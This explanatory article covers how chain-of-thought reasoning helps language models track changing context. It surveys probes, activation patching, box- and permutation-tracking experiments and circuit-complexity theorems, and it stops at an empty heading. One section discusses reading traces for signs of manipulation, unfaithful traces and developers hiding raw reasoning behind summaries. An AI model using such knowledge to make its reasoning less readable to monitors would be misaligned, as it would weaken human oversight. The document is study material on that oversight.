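# Chain-of-thought reasoning in AI models: how it supports context tracking and whether it shows the real computation

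## What a reasoning model is and what tracking context requires

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. These steps are its chain of thought, and their text is called the trace. The trace may contain partial sums for an arithmetic problem, or, for a programming task, a guess about where a bug is, a check of that guess, and then a better guess.

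Reasoning models score much higher than their predecessors on hard mathematics and code. They also tend to be better at context tracking, which means using earlier text correctly at a later point. For example, an assistant that has been renaming and deleting files for an hour has to act on the files that exist now, and it can't identify those from the original list alone. Written steps seem to help with this. Because people can read the steps, they also look like a record of how the model arrived at its answer. How far to trust them as a record depends on three things: whether the model needs the steps to get the answer, whether the answer depends on the steps once they are written, and whether the steps report what actually produced the answer. These are easy to confuse, but a trace can meet one of these conditions and fail another.

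### The forward pass

Nearly all of today's leading language models are transformers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, digits and punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers, typically several dozen. In each layer, an attention step lets the vector at one position take in information from the vectors at earlier positions, so that the second mention of a file can draw on the first. The model computes how much weight to give each position from the vectors themselves. A small network then transforms each vector separately. The numbers at every stage are called the model's activations. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and software picks one. One run through all the layers is called a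 forward pass and yields a single token.

The model adds the chosen token to the end of the text and feeds it into the bottom layer on the next forward pass. Inside the network, information moves up through the layers and forward along the text, but never from a higher layer to a lower one. If the model works out in its upper layers that a file is locked, the lower layers cannot use that result at the next position unless a token carries it. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain of thought as a transformer's working memory and argues that any sufficiently long sequence of dependent steps has to pass through written tokens at some point.

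A forward pass also has a fixed number of layers, however hard the question. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) suggested that this partly explained why the models of the time failed at long addition. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) adds that a single pass has no mechanism for choosing the next step from an intermediate result, or for stopping once it has reached the goal. A model that writes its steps can do both, because each new token starts another pass over text that includes the earlier results. Still, models now solve a fair number of problems without writing any steps.

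### From scratchpads to reinforcement learning

Nye and colleagues trained transformers to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, the training text shows that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and finally the answer, 86. The researchers trained the models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on sums of nine and ten. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while those with one improved steadily as model size grew. In a second experiment, a model of about 137 billion parameters learned to predict the output of short Python programs by writing down each line as it ran and the value of every variable after it. It predicted 41.5% of outputs correctly on simple synthetic programs, compared with 20% when the same model was trained to give the output directly. Predicting a program's output requires keeping up with changing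 facts, since a variable's final value depends on the steps that came before.

A large enough model can write out its reasoning in steps without special training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples in the prompt, each with its steps written out, and the model imitated the pattern on a new question. This more than doubled the solve rate of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The gains appeared only at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent steps that made no sense, and they often did worse than without them. One of the tasks was about a coin that some people flip and others leave alone. The steps in its worked example are to count the flips, note that the number is odd, and conclude that the coin has turned over.

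In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to use its chain of thought productively, whereas prompting only draws out steps that a model can already write. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high school students, with one attempt at each, while the company's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking on each problem.

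The Chinese company DeepSeek published its method in more detail. In DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training begins with a model called R1-Zero, which writes 16 responses to each question. A set of rules then scores every response for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning between the right markers. The training signal for response $i$, with score $r_i$, is its advantage over the rest of the group:

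$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training raises the probability of the tokens in above-average responses and lowers it for those in below-average ones. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the same 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, although the training did not reward length. They also included more checking and changes of approach.

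Nobody had rewarded the content of the steps either. Training made any text that preceded a correct answer more likely, whether or not it was faithful, meaning an accurate account of how the model reached the answer. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the version it released as R1, DeepSeek first trained on thousands of examples written in a more conversational style, then added a reward equal to the share of the trace's words that were in the target language, which slightly reduced accuracy. The readable trace of a finished product can therefore reflect its developer's style preferences as well as what the problem required.

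As of the end of 2026, the strongest commercial models reason before answering. Anthropic's developer page *Thinking* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models on which customers cannot switch thinking off, though a model may still skip it on a simple request. OpenAI's page *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning effort for that model, from low to max, and OpenAI's guide to reasoning uses the newer GPT-6.2 Astra as its example. Google's Gemini 3 series also reasons before answering.

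### Raw traces and summaries

Users of these products mostly do not see the trace. When OpenAI announced o1, it chose to hide the raw chain of thought and show a summary written by a model. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and safety. The company wanted to be able to monitor the trace for signs of behavior such as manipulation. That requires not training the trace to comply with policy or match user preferences, and OpenAI did not want to show the public such unpolished text.

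Other developers now do much the same. Anthropic states that what customers see is "never the raw chain of thought". A different model writes a summary, which recent Claude models leave out unless the customer asks for it. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes summaries of the model's raw thoughts, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes an optional summary in place of the reasoning tokens. All three companies still charge customers for the full trace.

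This seriously restricts research. A summary may leave out the mistaken step that explains an error. Outsiders also can't change a step in the trace and see whether the answer changes, which is the most direct test of whether the answer depends on that step. Anthropic sends customers an encrypted copy of the reasoning and restores the original from it on the next turn. If the visible text was omitted, anything a customer types in its place has no effect. Studies that read or edit raw traces therefore either use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, or come from developers and outsiders they have given access. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how to return the raw text of the company's open-weight model, but excludes its hosted models. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) uses two small open models from the Qwen family,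 with about 8 and 9 billion parameters. Findings on models of that size may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

### Retrieval, binding and update

A model's context is all the text it has as input: the instructions, the conversation so far, the results of any tools. It can be very long. GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 922,000 tokens of input. It does not always include the model's own earlier reasoning, since many systems drop the trace of one turn before the next begins. Having a fact somewhere in the context is also a good deal less than using it correctly, which takes three things:

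- **Retrieval** is finding the relevant pieces of earlier text.
- **Binding** is attaching each piece to the right entity.
- **State update** is working out the current value when events have changed it. Researchers call this part state tracking.

Mouseli and Moayedi built a small test environment in which all three matter. The model has to archive unlocked log files without touching the locked ones. The opening message states whether each file is locked. Later, a background job toggles the locks on individual files and reports which file it changed, but not whether that file is now locked. A short program that replays the history recovers every file's current lock state exactly, so the context always contains enough information to tell which files are locked.

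This example has three files and four such events. The model receives only the opening values and the four announcements in the left-hand column. The other columns show the values after each event, which are not in the text it receives.

| Text in the context | alpha.log | beta.log | gamma.log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening list | locked | unlocked | unlocked |
| Event 1: toggle on alpha.log | unlocked | unlocked | unlocked |
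| Event 2: toggle on beta.log | unlocked | locked | unlocked |
| Event 3: toggle on gamma.log | unlocked | locked | locked |
| Event 4: toggle on beta.log | unlocked | unlocked | locked |

Suppose the model acts on the last written value for each file. Those values are all in the opening list, where alpha.log is locked and beta.log and gamma.log are unlocked. The model would archive beta.log and gamma.log and leave alpha.log where it is. But gamma.log is now locked, so moving it breaks the rule, and alpha.log is now unlocked and should have gone to the archive. The model gets beta.log right only because two toggles cancel out. Searching the text more carefully would not help, because the current values are not written there.

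The correct rule is short. If $s_0$ is a file's opening value, with 1 for locked and 0 for unlocked, and $k$ is the number of toggles on that file, the current value is

$$s = (s_0 + k) \bmod 2.$$

An even number of toggles leaves the lock as it was and an odd number reverses it, as with the coin in Wei and colleagues' example. Applying this rule requires retrieval and binding as well as the update. A model that overlooks event 1 will report alpha.log as locked, and one that attributes event 4 to gamma.log will get both beta.log and gamma.log wrong. A model can do this work in its trace, for instance by stating after event 3 that gamma.log is now locked. The current value is then in the text, at least until gamma.log is toggled again.

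Toggles are a fairly easy case of state tracking. Only their number matters, so a model could count them in any order. But when people swap the contents of boxes, the order of the swaps can affect where things end up.

### Probes and activation patching

A wrong answer does not show which part of tracking failed. For example, a model would answer "locked" for alpha.log whether it overlooked event 1 or repeated the opening list. Researchers therefore also look at the model's activations, mainly with two tools.

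A probe is a simple classifier that reads a piece of information out of a network's activations. To build one for alpha.log, a researcher runs the model on many different histories, saves the vector $h$ at a chosen layer and position each time, and labels it with the true state of the lock. The researcher then fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive when the file is locked and negative when it is not, and tests the result on histories not used in the fitting. High accuracy means that the information is present in a form that a simple rule can extract, but not that the model uses it. Activations also contain information about the text that doesn't affect the output, and the probe may be relying on clues in the wording. Mouseli and Moayedi checked for this with a second classifier that used only weighted word counts. For Qwen3-8B, the probes reached a balanced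 accuracy of 0.79, where guessing gives 0.5, and the word-count classifier reached 0.77. This suggests that the probes found little information beyond what was already available from the surface of the text.

Activation patching tests for use directly, by intervening. The researcher prepares two histories that differ in one fact, say whether alpha.log starts out locked or unlocked, and runs the model on both. During the "unlocked" run, the researcher replaces the activations at one layer and a few positions with those saved from the "locked" run. The researcher then compares some measure of the output, such as the log-probability of the command that moves the file, across three runs: $x_U$ is its value in the ordinary "unlocked" run, $x_L$ in the "locked" run and $x_P$ in the run with the replacement. The share of the difference that the replacement recovers is

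$$R = \frac{x_P - x_U}{x_L - x_U}.$$

An $R$ near 0 means that those activations made no difference to the output, and an $R$ near 1 means that they were enough to turn one result into the other. Mouseli and Moayedi patched Qwen3-8B in two settings, one where it had to answer a question about a lock and one where it had to issue a command. The answer depended mostly on activations at the words of the question. The command depended much more on the history before it, where patching recovered up to 0.57 of the difference. So a researcher who read the lock's value from the model's answer would be examining a different part of the computation from the one that drives the action. A high $R$ also doesn't show that the model has the facts right. When a toggle had made the opening value obsolete and Qwen3-8B used it anyway, patching the history recovered 0.81 of the difference in the command.

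## Tracking a changing situation without written reasoning

Researchers can use probes and patching to study how a model handles a changing situation when it has to answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning. Much of this work uses a task from Kim and Schuster's *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023). A text lists the contents of seven boxes, then describes up to 12 operations that add a new object to a box, remove an object, or move one to another box. The text stops partway through a sentence about one of the boxes, and the model has to complete it. For example, the apple starts in Box 0, the peach in Box 1, and the clock and the jar in Box 2. Someone puts the watch into Box 1, removes the jar from Box 2, and moves the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 now contains the peach, the watch and the apple, although no single sentence lists all three together.

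Few models could track a changing situation without written reasoning in 2023. GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening description, but GPT-3.5, trained on code as well as ordinary text, gave a box's exact contents in more than 25% of cases after seven operations on that box. Kim and Schuster speculate that training on code helps because writing correct code requires keeping track of variables' values.

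They also showed that this ability is easy to overestimate. In an earlier experiment by Li, Nye and Andreas, a probe of a model's activations had correctly identified the contents of about three quarters of the beakers. But in 87.6% of the cases the beaker still held its original contents or ended up empty, so there was little to track. In the remaining cases, the probe was right only 3.1% of the time.

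### What the model has worked out when it answers

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B on the box task. Each text ended with a phrase like "Box 1 contains the", which the model had to complete by naming an object. Most of the results are for CodeLlama-13B.

A model could do this by updating a representation of all seven boxes as it reads, or by gathering the information it needs only when it reaches the question. To find out which, the researchers trained three sets of probes on the activations at the final "the". Each set had one probe for each of the 100 possible objects. The global probes were trained to predict which box, if any, contained the object. The local probes were trained to predict only whether the object was in the box that the question was about, and the mention probes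 whether the object had appeared in the text at all.

For objects that the text mentioned, the global probes' accuracy stayed below 0.3 (guessing gives about 0.12), while the local probes reached nearly 0.9 (guessing gives 0.5). The mention probes also did well. So when the model answers, its activations contain information about which objects have been mentioned and which are in the relevant box, but the probes could recover little about where the other objects are.

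The local figure overstates how well the probes did, because most of the objects in a text are not in the box in question and a probe can score well by usually answering no. The local probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they placed there belonged. Similar probes did much worse earlier in the text, at the box numbers in the sentences describing the operations. They found 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of those they placed there belonged. These results make it unlikely that the model keeps a fuller record of the boxes in a form as easy to read as the final answer. It could still store one in a more complicated form, which a linear probe can miss.

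Tang and colleagues conclude that CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B collect the relevant information from all the sentences in parallel. They tested whether the models instead go through the operations in order after reaching the question, handling one after another in successive layers. If they did, the box's earlier contents should be readable in lower layers than its final contents. Tang and colleagues trained separate probes for each earlier state and found no such sequence in either model.

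These models are unreliable at the task. Without worked examples in the prompt, CodeLlama-13B gave a box's exact contents less than a third of the time, even after a single operation on it. Llama-3.1-70B did much better with two examples, but its accuracy fell from 91.3% after one operation to 57.3% after seven. The layer experiment used only texts that the model had answered correctly, so its findings describe only how these models reach correct answers.

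### How the models add and remove objects

Each attention step in a transformer has several parts, called heads, that compute their own weights and can therefore draw on different parts of the text. By patching the outputs of individual heads in CodeLlama-13B, Tang and colleagues traced how an object that someone puts into a box gets into the answer. They found four groups of heads, each of which passes information to the next:

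1. In the early layers, heads at the box number in the "put" sentence take in that sentence, including the position of the object.
2. In the middle layers, heads at the box number in the question look back to the earlier mention of the same number and pick up that position.
3. Other middle-layer heads carry the position to the last word of the text.
4. In the later layers, heads at the last word go to that position and copy the object found there.

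The heads in the middle of this chain pass on an object's position in the text rather than its name. Tang and colleagues showed this by copying activations from a run on one text, where the answer was the second object in the opening description, into a run on another, where it was the first. The model then named the second object in the new text.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) had already described a similar chain in a version of the task with seven boxes and no operations. CodeLlama-13B seems to treat a "put" sentence much like another line of the opening description. It uses partly different heads for the two, but they do similar jobs and encode the position in much the same way. This works for finding one object but often not for listing them all. In texts with a single "put" operation, the model's first word was a correct object 91% of the time, but the whole answer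 was right only about 19% of the time. The model usually listed either the original objects or the added ones, and rarely both.

Removal is harder to study because success means a word does not appear. Tang and colleagues compared the model's scores for each object with and without a sentence about removal. Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text but raised those of the removed objects less, so the removed objects dropped in the ranking. This happened even when the sentence was about a different box from the one in the question.

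The researchers then trained probes to tell whether an object was in a box, had been removed from it, or had never been there. The probes could do this both at the object's name in the removal sentence and at the box number. Erasing the information at the object's name in the early layers brought the removed object back into the answer, but erasing it at the box number did not. The model therefore seems to mark the object as removed without using the information about which box it was removed from.

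This shortcut works in the original task because each object exists only once. After someone takes the jar out of Box 2, there is no jar anywhere else. Tang and colleagues also wrote 300 texts for each of three cases where the shortcut should fail. The table gives the share of texts in which the model wrongly left the object out, then the share of these failures that the researchers could repair by erasing the removal mark at the best single layer.

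| What happens in the text | CodeLlama-13B: failed | Repaired | Llama-3.1-70B: failed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, but the text says to remove it from Box 0 | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and someone removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Someone removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it into Box 0 | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

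The case with two pills is the clearest evidence. The instruction about the hat is faulty, and a human reader might also wonder whether the writer had mixed up the boxes. Erasing the removal mark helped CodeLlama-13B much less in the peach case, probably because the model also has to account for the order of the two events. Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed in that case, so its 50% repair rate is based on about three texts. The larger model evidently handles order in some way that the removal mark alone does not explain. Tang and colleagues looked for the specific heads responsible for removal but did not find them.

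### Combining changes before applying them

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found a more systematic method in models they had trained specifically to track state. The models had to follow three or five objects through a series of rearrangements, or permutations. The researchers mainly used Pythia-160M, a small open model. They trained it on sequences of 100 permutations to give the current arrangement after each one, with a single forward pass per answer.

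The order in which permutations are applied matters. Suppose three cups contain A, B and C. Swapping the contents of cups 1 and 2, and then those of cups 2 and 3, gives B, C, A. The same swaps in the opposite order give C, A, B. But the two swaps in the first order can be combined into one rule: the contents of cup 1 go to cup 3, those of cup 2 to cup 1, and those of cup 3 to cup 2. A model can compute this rule without information about what is in the cups.

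Some of the trained models behaved as if they were using this fact. In what Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm, the first layer combines neighboring permutations into pairs, the second combines pairs into fours, and so on. If $h_{t,\ell}$ is the combined rule that the model has at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_{t,\ell} = h_{t-2^{\ell-1},\,\ell-1}\; h_{t,\,\ell-1},$$

where the rule on the left of the product applies first. Each layer doubles the number of permutations covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 of them. In between, the model has rules for getting from one arrangement to another, and it may never represent most of the arrangements along the way.

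Other models used a variant that Li and colleagues call the parity-associative algorithm. Any permutation is equivalent to either an even or an odd number of swaps. The model can determine which applies to the whole sequence by counting the odd permutations in it. This rules out half of the possible arrangements (3 of 6 with three objects, or 60 of 120 with five). The model then uses the layer-by-layer method to choose among the rest.

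In a patching experiment, Li and colleagues changed the first permutation in a sequence, then restored the original activations for a stretch at the start. In the lower layers, restoring a short stretch was enough to bring back the original answer. In higher layers, the stretch they had to restore grew roughly exponentially, as expected if each layer combines twice as much of the sequence as the one before. In some models, a probe could detect whether the number of swaps was even or odd well before it could detect the arrangement. The researchers found no sign that any model applied the permutations one by one.

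Which method a model learned depended on its architecture and starting weights, and sometimes just on the order of the training data. Pythia models already trained on ordinary text tended to use the associative algorithm. Li and colleagues could switch them to the variant by first training them only to predict whether the number of swaps was even or odd. Models with the plain associative algorithm generally handled long sequences better, but accuracy dropped sharply in both groups once sequences exceeded a certain length, usually close to the training length.

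### Why the two results differ

Tang and colleagues suspect that their models had less need to combine operations because the sentences name the objects. The last sentence that mentions the apple establishes its location, and a model can find that sentence without following earlier moves. An instruction to swap the contents of cups 2 and 3 does not name the contents, so this shortcut is not available. Kim and Schuster had earlier tested similar instructions, which moved the contents of one box to another without naming the objects. GPT-3.5 handled some of these correctly, but its performance quickly fell toward a guessing baseline as the number of operations grew.

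*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) isolates this difference by turning the same sequences into several versions. In one version, each change gives a variable a new value, so the last value written is the current one. In the hardest version, many of the changes swap the values of two variables. Two open Olmo models with 7 billion parameters chose the right final state from five options about 90% of the time in the first version. In the hardest version, they did no better than chance at any sequence length, even with the best of six wordings. General training on text evidently had not taught these models to combine swaps.

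Li and colleagues trained their model very differently, giving it the correct arrangement after every permutation in about 900,000 sequences. Their results show that a transformer can learn to combine changes, at least up to some length. Tang and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because they show what models trained on general text and code do when they can often look the answer up. Li and colleagues leave open whether models also use the methods they identified when a situation is described in ordinary language.

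### Recomputing a state or carrying it forward

There is a general reason to expect transformers to rely on the text in this way. A system that maintains a state updates it with each new event:

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state after event $x_t$. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, point out that a transformer can only do this by moving up through its layers. If one layer holds the old state, the new one has to appear in a higher layer, and after enough updates there are no layers left. Proofs about what a fixed number of layers can compute make part of this argument precise.

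A model can lose track of a situation well before it runs out of layers. In one of Mozer and colleagues' examples, Fred takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash first gave advice on footwear for a river bank, then said that Fred was very likely to find an ATM there. Work by Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun on a smaller model, Gemma2-9B, suggests why. The model identified the bank as a river bank only in its upper layers, so its lower layers could not use that result when they processed later words. Mozer and colleagues note that newer models make this mistake much less often.

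A transformer often does well anyway because it can go back to the whole text and compute the state from the beginning:

$$s_t = g(s_0, x_1, \dots, x_t).$$

Mozer and colleagues describe this as turning a state-tracking problem into retrieval from the context. Some problems, such as finding the last value of a variable, require little more than retrieval, but for others $g$ has to combine many events, as Li and colleagues' models did.

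A recurrent network works more like the first equation. It keeps a vector of fixed size and updates it at each token, without going back over the earlier text. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard et al., 2026) compares how much data transformers and recurrent networks need, using more than 200,000 training runs. The main task was to add a series of numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number $m$. With $m=2$, the task is to tell whether the total is odd, much like the lock toggles. The transformers had six layers, and the main recurrent networks had only one.

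When the training data gave only the final answer, the transformers failed on all but the smallest problems, while the recurrent networks learned longer ones from far fewer examples. The transformers did much better when they could write down the running totals after reading the numbers. With $m=5$ and sequences of up to 20 numbers, they needed about 1,700 examples to learn the task this way, compared with about 2 million when they had to give each running total as soon as they read the corresponding number, in a single forward pass.

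The researchers also checked whether learning to handle one length helped with others. For lengths from 2 to $L$, they calculated

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n^*}{N_{\text{joint}}^*},$$

where $N_n^*$ is the number of examples needed to train a model on length $n$ alone, and $N_{\text{joint}}^*$ is the number needed to train one model on all the lengths together. If a model learns one update rule and reuses it, $\kappa$ should be well above 1. This was so for the recurrent networks, except when they had to write out all the running totals at the end. For transformers $\kappa$ was around 1 or lower, and only 0.28 when they wrote out the totals. In that case, a single model for all lengths needed more than three times as much data as a separate model for each length. Written steps made the task much easier to learn, then, but they did not lead these small transformers to a rule that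 worked at every length.

Experiments on other tasks gave similar results. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) wrote permutations as computer code with occasional printouts of the variables. Some types of recurrent networks learned to track the permutations, but transformers did not. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, recurrent networks trained on sequences of up to 256 changes remained accurate on sequences of 64,000, except when the changes included swaps. Transformers did not fully learn the swaps even at their training lengths.

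Recurrent networks have drawbacks too. A fixed-size vector can't hold everything in a long text, which is probably why they did poorly at writing out the running totals after reading all the numbers. Updating a state token by token can also make training slow, because a computer can't process the whole text in parallel.

### Does reconstructing a state count as tracking it?

Mozer and colleagues distinguish looking something up from maintaining a state. It seems too strict to count only the second as tracking, which would mean that the models in Tang and colleagues' experiments mostly don't track the boxes. Kim and Schuster point out that few people could remember the contents of seven boxes while listening to a list of changes, but the two researchers had no trouble with the text in front of them. It would be odd to say that someone who rereads a page has not followed what happened on it.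 If the events in the text determine the state, a correct method will give the same answer whether it runs during reading or afterward.

Maintaining a state can help catch mistakes. Someone who already knows that the hat is in Box 3 can spot the error in an instruction to remove it from Box 0. A model that works out a box's contents only when asked has nothing to compare the instruction with when it arrives. Asking about the state may also cause the model to compute something it otherwise would not, which makes the state readouts in the lock experiment harder to interpret.

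A model also cannot reconstruct the state when the text does not determine it. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 (Fast) to think of a number between 1 and 100 and respond to guesses. It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70, which no number can satisfy. Without a reasoning trace, the model had nowhere in the text to keep a number. But it could have stayed consistent by checking its earlier answers, so this single example shows that it failed to reconstruct the possible range as well as to maintain a number.

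A better test is whether a method gives the right state for every history it may have to handle, including those where the order of events matters or two objects have the same name. By this standard, the associative algorithm counts as state tracking, up to the length at which it breaks down. CodeLlama-13B's method of removing objects does not, because it depends on each object existing only once. Either kind of method could get every removal in the original box task right, so a good score there is not enough to show that a model tracks the boxes.

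## Why written steps allow longer computations

A model that combines permutations in pairs needs one more layer each time the list doubles in length, but its number of layers is fixed. Writing out steps gets around this limit because each new token starts another forward pass. How much this extends what the model can compute depends on how many tokens it writes relative to the length of its input. Theorists have worked out this relationship fairly precisely, though some of their results rest on unproved conjectures.

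### Circuit depth

Theorists describe a computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates joined by wires. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other's results can work at the same time, so depth measures the serial part of a computation, which extra processors can't speed up. If each gate adds two numbers, adding eight numbers takes seven gates but a depth of only three. Four gates add the numbers in pairs, two more add those sums in pairs, and the last gate adds the two remaining sums.

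Complexity theory sorts problems by how the depth has to grow with the length $n$ of the input, as long as the size grows no faster than some power of $n$. Three classes are relevant here:

- $AC^0$ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input is, with NOT gates and with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs.
- $TC^0$ also has a fixed depth but allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. This makes counting easy.
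- $NC^1$ allows only two inputs per gate, but the depth can grow in proportion to $\log n$.

Each class contains the one before it. A transformer that answers immediately belongs in $TC^0$, at least in the usual mathematical models. An attention step is largely a weighted sum over the positions in the text, and majority gates can add any number of terms at a fixed depth. The small network that follows each attention step also has a fixed depth, so a fixed stack of these layers does too. A longer text makes the circuit wider but no deeper. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside $TC^0$.

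### Five cups and a list of swaps

Five cups hold the objects A, B, C, D and E, and someone swaps the contents of two cups at a time. The model reads the starting arrangement and the instructions in the left-hand column, and must say what cup 3 holds at the end.

| Instruction | Cup 1 | Cup 2 | Cup 3 | Cup 4 | Cup 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening arrangement | A | B | C | D | E |
| Swap cups 1 and 3 | C | B | A | D | E |
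| Swap cups 3 and 5 | C | B | E | D | A |
| Swap cups 2 and 4 | C | D | E | B | A |
| Swap cups 1 and 5 | A | D | E | B | C |
| Swap cups 3 and 4 | A | D | B | E | C |
| Swap cups 2 and 3 | A | B | D | E | C |

The answer is D.

Combining swaps into rules, as Li, Guo and Andreas's models did, takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds for $n$ swaps, which puts the problem in $NC^1$. A cleverer method might need only a fixed number of rounds for lists of any length. Such a method exists for four cups or fewer, because their rearrangements break down into a few stages of counting, much like counting lock toggles. Rearrangements of five cups don't break down this way.

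In 1986 David Barrington proved that the five-cup problem is as hard as any problem in $NC^1$. A circuit of fixed depth can translate any problem in that class into a list of rearrangements of five objects, and the combined rearrangement gives the answer. This also holds when only swaps are allowed, because a few swaps can produce any rearrangement. So if a transformer could solve the cup problem at every length in a single forward pass, circuits of fixed depth could solve everything in $NC^1$, and $TC^0$ and $NC^1$ would be the same class. If the two classes differ, no such transformer exists.

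The task is much easier if the model writes down the arrangement after each swap. At each step, it reads the last row, finds the next instruction and exchanges two entries, which requires the same small depth for the thousandth swap as for the first. There are only 120 possible arrangements, so each row takes a fixed number of tokens and the length of the trace is proportional to the number of swaps.

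### What the theorems prove

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, generalize this to other problems. Let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve by writing $t(n)$ steps on inputs of length $n$. They prove that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n)$$

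$$\mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2+n^2).$$

Here $\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))$ is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, can solve in about $t(n)$ steps, and $\mathsf{SPACE}$ is the set it can solve with a given amount of memory. The tilde means the bound ignores logarithmic factors. A transformer can therefore solve in $t(n)$ written steps any problem the machine can solve in that many steps, and the other two relations limit how much more it can solve.

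At each step in the proof, the transformer writes only the machine's new state, the symbols the machine has written and the direction it moves, rather than the machine's whole memory. To find what is stored at a given place in memory, the transformer looks back to the last step that wrote something there. An assistant could use a log of file operations in the same way, by searching for the latest entry about a file.

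Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) show in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer can simulate a circuit with $T$ gates by writing the value of one gate at each of $T$ steps. Attention fetches the gate's two inputs from the text, and the small network computes the result. Suppose a circuit flips input $x_1$ and then checks whether the result and $x_2$ are both 1. For $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$, the trace is "1 1". Once the model has written a value, the bottom layer can use it, so a deep circuit requires no more layers than a shallow one. This is consistent with an earlier experiment in which Wei and colleagues prompted a model to write a row of dots in place of its reasoning. The dots carried no intermediate values, and the model did no better than when it answered directly.

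L is the class of problems that a machine can solve with memory proportional to $\log n$, and P is the class it can solve in polynomial time.

| Written steps | Merrill and Sabharwal | Li, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | Within $TC^0$ (from earlier work) | Within $AC^0$ if each number has a fixed number of bits; within $TC^0$ if the bits grow with $\log n$ |
| About $\log n$ | Within L | Same limits as with no steps |
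| Proportional to $n$ | Everything a Turing machine can do in linear time, including the cup problem | Everything that circuits with about $n$ gates can do, including the cup problem |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly P | Exactly P/poly, which is like P but allows a different circuit for each input length |

The difference in the last row arises because Li, Liu and colleagues allow a different transformer for each input length, while Merrill and Sabharwal use one for all lengths.

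A few written steps add little because a wide circuit can try every possible trace at once and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. If each token is 0 or 1 and the model writes 10 of them, there are only 1,024 possible traces. For an input of $n = 1{,}024$ tokens, 10 is $\log_2 n$, and in general the number of traces for $\log n$ steps grows only as a power of $n$. With $n$ steps there are $2^n$ traces, which is too many to try.

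One of these results does not depend on a conjecture. Theorists proved decades ago that $AC^0$ circuits cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. Li, Liu and colleagues' result therefore implies that a transformer whose numbers have a fixed number of bits can't track whether a lock is open over arbitrarily long histories of toggles unless it writes out steps. It can if the number of steps is proportional to the length of the history, $n$. If the precision grows with $\log n$, the transformer can count toggles without writing, and the known advantage of writing on problems like the five cups depends on conjectures.

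The limits in these theorems are better supported than the abilities. Merrill and Sabharwal's limits hold for ordinary designs, but the constructions they use to prove the abilities rely on an idealized form of attention, which spreads its weight evenly over the best-matching positions, and a slightly unusual way of rescaling activations. A polynomial number of steps can also be far too many to run. For example, their method takes at most about $n^2$ steps for an input of $n$ tokens to determine whether one point in a network of one-way links leads to another, which is $10^{10}$ steps for 100,000 tokens.

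### Whether the conjectures still stand

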